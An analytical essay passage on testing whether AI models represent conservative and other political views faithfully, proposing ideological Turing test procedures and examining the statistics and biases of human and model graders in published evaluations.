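If suspicion does lower agreement, it can make a faithful model fail. Suppose judges rate a statement one point lower on a 7-point scale when they suspect a machine wrote it, and they suspect 60% of the model's statements but only 20% of those by real conservatives. The model's average will then be 0.4 points lower than the conservatives' even if its arguments are identical to theirs. If the test allows a margin of half a point, a slight difference in content would be enough to fail the model.

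Suspicion that a machine wrote an answer could also affect the two wings differently. In the edited answers, participants took words associated with weighing costs and benefits, such as "save", as signs of machine writing. Conservative judges might therefore suspect a free-market argument about prices and consumers more often than an appeal to God and the family ranch, whoever wrote them.

Asking judges about machine authorship only after they have marked the answers can limit the effect of their suspicions on the marks. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults compared pairs of moral judgments and said which they agreed with more, believing that people had written all of them. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written some and asked participants to identify them. Organisers of a political test can do the same, provided that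 they tell the judges the truth at the end. The judges' responses also show whether the model's low marks come mainly from those who thought they were reading a machine.

### A test on lab-grown meat

The following procedure would test how well a model represents American conservatism on lab-grown meat. The numbers are a reasonable minimum for a margin of 10 percentage points.

1. Write down the exact version of the model, its instructions and the margins for a pass before collecting any answers. Use 10 percentage points for the share of statements that judges call genuine and half a point for agreement on a 7-point scale.

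2. Recruit conservatives from one national sample and sort them into market-minded and traditionalist groups with a short questionnaire. Ask 40 from each group to write and 250 others from each group to judge. Pay 40 liberals to write as conservatives, half in each wing's voice, with a bonus for convincing the judges.

3. Have small groups of conservatives, none of them judges, draft ten questions, and rewrite these in neutral language. Include the ban and a five-year moratorium like South Dakota's. Add a case that columnists haven't discussed, such as a ranchers' cooperative that wants to sell meat grown from its own cattle's cells. Keep the questions about feedlots and subsidies for a separate part of the test.

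4. Ask each conservative to answer two of the ten questions honestly, giving reasons. Put the same questions to the model in separate conversations, half the time as a market-minded conservative and half as a traditionalist. Keep the first answer each time, since choosing the best of several would flatter the model.

5. Have an editor who doesn't know the sources put all the statements into plain prose of similar length. Ask the conservative writers to confirm that the editing hasn't changed their meaning. Add a few crude parodies to catch careless judges.

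6. Show each judge four real statements, four by the model, two by the liberals and one parody, in random order. The real statements and the model's should include two from each wing. Ask first how far the judge agrees, then whether a conservative wrote it, and only after the last statement whether any seemed to come from a machine. Also ask how often the judge uses chatbots, because Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers.

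7. Compare the model's market-minded statements with real market-minded ones, and its traditionalist statements with real traditionalist ones, separately for each group of judges. Each comparison will have 500 judgments of real statements and 500 of the model's. Require the model to stay within the margins in both directions. Report the liberals' results beside the model's.

8. Repeat some questions with clues about the user's politics, and have people who can't see the clues record the position in each answer. If the position changes with the user more often than it changes between repeated runs without clues, don't pass the model, however well it did with the judges.

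9. Ask the model for a hundred short statements by conservatives in general, without assigning a wing. Compare the mix of positions and reasons with a survey of conservatives. A model that produces a hundred free-market arguments fails this part even if every one of them is convincing.

10. Put the questions about feedlots and subsidies to the model and to the conservative writers. Have judges from both wings and several scholars mark whether each answer follows from the principles it relies on, and publish the judges' and the scholars' marks separately.

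## Checking the graders, human and automated

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test, which it explained as describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". This is close to the agreement criterion, and only members of a side can say whether a description meets it. The evaluation in the same post instead used one of Anthropic's own models to grade whether models treat opposing requests alike.

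### Paired prompts

Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approached the same topic from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The pairs covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on three criteria.

The main criterion, even-handedness, is whether the two replies are similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges the opposing view, for instance with a sentence beginning "however", and whether the model refuses the request.

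Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of replies. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

A model could get full marks for even-handedness and still misrepresent both sides. Suppose it writes one essay for banning lab-grown meat, arguing that science is dangerous, and one against, arguing that companies should be free to sell anything. If the essays are equally long, fluent and well sourced, the pair is even-handed. But DeSantis's supporters would not recognise their view in the first, and Paul Mueller, who accepts rules against fraud, would not recognise his in the second.

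The criterion about opposing views conflicts with the ideological Turing test, because a model that stops to present the other side's case is easier to identify as an impostor. Anthropic has also rewarded Claude in training for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That is sensible when a model speaks in its own voice, but a model imitating a conservative or a liberal has to sound like one. A good score on Anthropic's evaluation and a pass in an ideological Turing test are therefore evidence of different abilities.

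Anthropic's stated standard combines two aims, giving the best case for a view (steelmanning) and describing the view in a way its holders would recognise. It mentions the ideological Turing test in a sentence about giving "the best case" for most viewpoints, but the best case for a view may not be one that its holders recognise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's long description of how it wants Claude to behave, keeps only the first aim. Its passage on political topics asks for the best case for most viewpoints but doesn't mention the ideological Turing test, or whether a side would recognise the description of its views.

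Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the same update, three outside organisations are helping with a broader review of how Anthropic's models handle political conversations and free expression. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

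In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for its three newest models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also tested two of those models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, using a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated between 34 and 36 of the pairs even-handed. This is reassuring, but 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, and 36 out of 36 with a rate above about 90%. A test this small can't distinguish a true rate of 95% from one of 99%.

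### Agreement between graders

To check the grader, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same replies. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people. These figures support that conclusion, but they don't establish that the models' grades were correct.

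The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because most pairs passed. The six models' even-handedness scores average 89.5%. If two graders each passed 89.5% of pairs at random, without reading them, they would agree on

0.895² + 0.105² ≈ 81%

of the pairs. An agreement of 92% therefore covers a little under 60% of the distance between chance and perfection. The same baseline may not apply to the human raters, who took part in a different evaluation.

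The 92% agreement also doesn't show how accurate the graders are. Two graders who are each right 96% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on about 92% of pairs. Two graders who are each right only 70% of the time can agree just as often if they make the same mistake on 26% of the pairs.

Two language models used as graders are likely to share mistakes, since their developers train them on much the same text. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models labelling news articles often marked neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Two graders with these tendencies would often agree that a neutral article leans left, and a third model from another company might only make the wrong answer look more certain.

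Disagreement between graders can be more useful than agreement. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, the largest gap between its grades and Claude's was for Llama 4, so the company read some of the replies. It found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs of replies that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one reply said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. In others, both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The two graders had applied the same instructions differently, and the people who wrote the instructions could then decide which interpretation they wanted.

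Some disagreement may also come from differences in strictness rather than ability. The Claude grader worked from the probability it assigned to each verdict, while GPT-5 gave only the verdict, so Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both. Two graders can be equally good at telling balanced pairs from unbalanced ones and still pass different numbers of them because one is stricter, as with trusting and suspicious judges.

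Some comparisons remain valid even when two graders share an error. Researchers at Princeton had Americans in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts before and after the 2026 midterm elections. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes the second round, which had 167 participants. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), and weren't told whether ChatGPT had used its memory of the participant.

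With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the second figure was not quite statistically significant. If both graders rate everything half a point too far to the left, that error cancels out when the researchers subtract the ratings without memory from the ratings with it. But the same error would greatly affect the average rating of −0.92 that they report for a set of news questions. The Princeton researchers, who call their analysis preliminary, report no comparison with human raters, so nobody can say how much of that −0.92 comes from ChatGPT and how much from the graders.

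### Raters from both parties

Human raters have political views. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, made use of this by asking Americans of both parties how slanted models' answers seemed. They put 30 questions on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymous answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

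Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. In one example, an answer from one of Alibaba's models favoured abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. People rated this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more.

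Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant, which makes it hard to dismiss the result as Republican grievance. But Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw it in seven. Raters' politics therefore affected the labels. Similarly, Democrats in Mastroianni's study doubted statements by supposed Republicans more than other statements, whether or not the statements were real.

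The mix of raters can change a published score. Suppose Republicans rate an answer −1.5 and Democrats rate it −0.5. An evenly divided group gives it an average of −1.0, and a group that is 80% Democrats gives it −0.7. Publishing the two parties' ratings separately avoids this problem.

The difference between the parties doesn't show which was closer to the truth. Democrats may have overlooked a slant they agreed with, or Republicans may have seen slant in plain statements of fact. Hall acknowledges that whether a statement seems neutral may not show whether it is correct. The participants were also members of the public giving their impressions. Trained coders with detailed written criteria might be less affected by their own politics, though the criteria can introduce a slant too.

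These ratings also measure perceived slant rather than fidelity. A Republican can tell that the answer on the death penalty favours abolition without knowing whether it describes abolitionists' reasons well. An answer that sets out the conservative case exactly as conservatives would is bound to seem slanted to anyone who reads it on its own. To test fidelity, the researchers would have to ask Republicans whether answers that claim to describe Republican views do so accurately.

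### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post used the same 30 questions but had a reporter grade the answers instead of the thousands of raters (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper told six models to answer in no more than 30 words at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. The reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

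GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, and Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI, in 40%. The right-wing social media site Gab says it built its Arya model on conservative principles, but Arya still gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

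The newspaper checked consistency by asking every question five times and having a small OpenAI model label the answers. The model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. But Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the results, and Anthropic objected that few people use Claude this way. A thirty-word answer has little room for a second side, so the instructions may have produced some of the one-sidedness that the reporter measured.

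A critic of the test repeated it with two of the models and removed the newspaper's restrictions in stages. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication with the same instructions | about the same | 38% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the newspaper's instructions | 34% | 9% |
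| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Removing the instructions eliminated more than half of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers and about three-quarters of Claude's. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title looks harmless, but it seemed to matter more than the required reading level. The critic suspects that the word "essay" prompts a model to argue for one side, although the experiment was too small to confirm this.

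Some slant remained after these changes. When other models graded the last set of GPT-5.5's answers more strictly, they found at least some preference for the left in 73% of them, though most presented both sides. The figure for Claude was 30%. The newspaper's scoring counted an answer as balanced if it mentioned both sides, even if it then favoured one. The test may therefore have exaggerated how often models leave out the conservative side while missing milder preferences.

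The fringe questions are more relevant to fidelity. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The newspaper scored "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would reject it. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the newspaper counted this as balance. A model that described conservatism more accurately would not have attributed this view to conservatives, and so would have appeared biased against them.

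The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer scored as left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one scored as right-leaning. This is a simple way to let adherents correct the scoring. Comparing the reporter's labels with the model's would not have exposed the mistake, because both graders applied the same definitions. In the replication, a newer model matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels, reproducing whatever errors the definitions contained.

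A panel of conservatives would probably have spotted the problem immediately. A grader who understood conservatism well enough to pass as a conservative probably would have too, which is the best practical argument for certifying graders.

### A procedure for certification

None of these projects made its graders take an ideological Turing test before they began grading, and no one appears to have tried this kind of certification. It could work as follows for a grader of answers about conservatism and other traditions.

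1. Record exactly what the certificate will cover. For a program, this means the version of the model and its grading instructions.
2. Have the candidate write as an adherent of each tradition, and of each main wing within it, on cases too new for anyone to have published an answer.
3. Mix these statements with genuine ones, edit them all into the same style, and have a panel of adherents judge them without knowing who wrote what.
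4. Give the candidate a few hundred answers by other people and models to grade. Have adherents grade the same answers independently, then compare the marks.

Only the comparison of marks tests whether someone who imitates well also grades well. The earlier steps assume that someone who understands a view will grade it fairly, and there is already some evidence against relying on that assumption. Collins wrote answers that physicists rated almost as highly as their own, but then marked correct answers wrong because his knowledge was out of date. GPT-4 Turbo imitated British politicians convincingly, but GPT-4 was more easily fooled by imitation party statements than human readers were. A program also writes and grades under different instructions, so its performance may change more between the two tasks than a person's would.

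The answers for grading should vary in quality, and the organisers should plant mistakes in some of them. One might claim that all conservatives oppose the ban on lab-grown meat, and another might defend the ban with an argument that only an opponent would attribute to its supporters. Other answers should be accurate but unflattering, to test whether the candidate marks down an answer because its conclusion is unwelcome. Adherents may do this too, so the organisers should ask them whether the answer describes the tradition correctly rather than whether they like it.

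Adherents will disagree about some answers, which limits how well any candidate can do. The organisers can measure that limit by comparing each adherent's marks with the majority verdict of the others. If a typical adherent matches the majority on 80% of answers, it would be unreasonable to expect a candidate to match it on 95%. If a candidate matches the majority on 80% of 200 answers, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way.

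The organisers should also check which wing's answers each candidate misjudges. Suppose one candidate accepts 80% of the accurate answers from both the market-minded and the traditionalist wings, while another accepts 95% of the accurate market-minded answers and 65% of the accurate traditionalist ones. If there are equal numbers of each, both candidates accept 80% overall, but the second will make any model that speaks for traditionalists look worse than it is. With 100 answers from each wing, a difference of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance.

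If comparing marks is the real test of grading, the imitation is probably most useful for diagnosis. When a candidate's marks differ from the adherents', its attempt to write as a traditionalist may show whether it doesn't know the traditionalist argument or knows it but applies a stricter standard. Writing on new cases also lets the panel see reasoning that a list of marks would not show.

Requiring graders to pass the imitation test is harder to justify. Some people who know conservatism well write unconvincing conservative prose, and a program built only to assign marks may not be able to write at all. If such a grader's marks match those of adherents from both wings, failing the test is a weak reason to reject the grader.

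### How often the panel would be wrong

If organisers require a pass, they need enough judgments to tell good candidates from weak ones. Suppose judges call 55% of genuine statements genuine, as on the panel split evenly between market-minded and traditionalist conservatives. The organisers might allow a margin of 10 percentage points and pass any candidate whose statements judges call genuine at least 45% of the time, or in at least 18 of 40 judgments.

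A weak candidate, whose statements judges would call genuine 40% of the time in the long run, can expect 16 such verdicts out of 40. But the number varies by chance. If the judgments are independent, the probability of getting exactly k is

P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgments out of 40. Adding the probabilities from 18 to 40 gives about 31%, so almost one weak candidate in three passes. A good candidate, with a long-run rate of 60%, fails only about 2% of the time.

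| Judgments | "Genuine" verdicts required | Weak candidates (40%) who pass | Good candidates (60%) who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 31% | 2% |
| 40 | 20 | 13% | 7% |
| 160 | 72 | 11% | almost none |
| 160 | 80 | under 1% | under 1% |

Quadrupling the number of judgments while keeping the bar at 45% reduces the weak candidates' pass rate to 11%. Raising the bar to 50% then makes both kinds of error rare. With only 40 judgments, raising the bar reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

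These figures compare candidates whose long-run rates are fairly far apart. A candidate whose long-run rate is exactly 45% passes a 45% bar about half the time, however many judgments the organisers collect. To keep that candidate's chance of passing below 5% with 160 judgments, the organisers would have to require 83 "genuine" verdicts. A candidate with a long-run rate of 60% would still fail less than 2% of the time. The real requirement is somewhat stricter, because the organisers also have to estimate the 55% baseline from a limited number of judgments.

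How reliably a certificate identifies a good candidate depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are weak and 20 are good. With 40 judgments each and a bar of 18, about 25 of the weak applicants and nearly all of the good ones pass, so more than half of the certificates go to weak candidates. With 160 judgments each and a bar of 72, weak candidates still receive about 31% of the certificates.

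Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A weak candidate who can take the 40-judgment test three times has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. A program's developer could easily write ten versions of its instructions and submit each as a new candidate. If all ten are weak, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. Organisers should therefore limit the number of attempts, publish the failures, and use new questions each time.

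A candidate who must grade several traditions needs to pass the test for each one. With 40 judgments and a bar of 18 for each of six traditions, a good candidate has about an 11% chance of failing at least once. A candidate who is good at five and weak at the sixth still passes all six about 28% of the time. This candidate is especially dangerous because the overall result will look excellent, but the candidate may grade the sixth tradition unfairly.

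The calculations assume 40 independent judgments. If eight people read five statements each, and the correlation between any two judgments by the same person is 0.1, their 40 judgments are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Collecting more judgments also doesn't correct for a panel that comes mostly from one wing of the tradition.

### Adherents, mixed panels and agreement checks

Organisers could avoid certification, which infers people's grading ability from their writing, by having adherents grade the answers. Adherents can say directly whether a description matches their views. But American partisans recognised genuine members of their own party no better than chance, so organisers shouldn't assume that every conservative can grade answers about conservatism well. Adherents also have an interest in the result, and may mark down an accurate answer because it makes their side look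 bad or represents a wing they dislike.

Volume and cost are also obstacles. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations in Claude's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. No group of adherents could read more than a tiny fraction of them. Hall told Harrison that even surveys like the one on slant are too expensive to run regularly. Hall suggested that companies occasionally survey small groups of users and train models to predict their ratings, but said in 2025 that models couldn't yet do this accurately.

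Panels that mix conservatives, liberals and scholars are useful for testing whether a model treats the sides equally. If all three groups see the same slant, the slant is unlikely to come from the raters' own politics. Mixed panels are less suitable for deciding whether an account of conservatism is correct, because liberals could outvote conservatives on what conservatives believe, and an account acceptable to every group may be one that nobody would actually give.

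Checking whether automated graders agree with each other is by far the cheapest option, and organisers should use it to find vague instructions and careless grading. Two graders from different companies are better than two from the same one, though they may still make the same mistakes. High agreement is a reason to go on to the next check, which has to involve someone who knows the tradition.

An automated grader can do most of the work if adherents check a well-chosen sample of its marks. Suppose it grades 10,000 answers about conservatism and accepts 90% of them as accurate. Adherents from both wings then read a random 100 of the answers it accepted and a random 100 of those it rejected. They find that 15 of the accepted answers are wrong and 40 of the rejected ones are right. The corrected estimate of the share of accurate answers is

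0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 40% = 80.5%

The grader's own figure of 90% was therefore almost 10 points too high, and 200 readings were enough to show this. If the organisers sample market-minded and traditionalist answers separately, they can also find out whether the grader makes most of its mistakes on one of the two groups.
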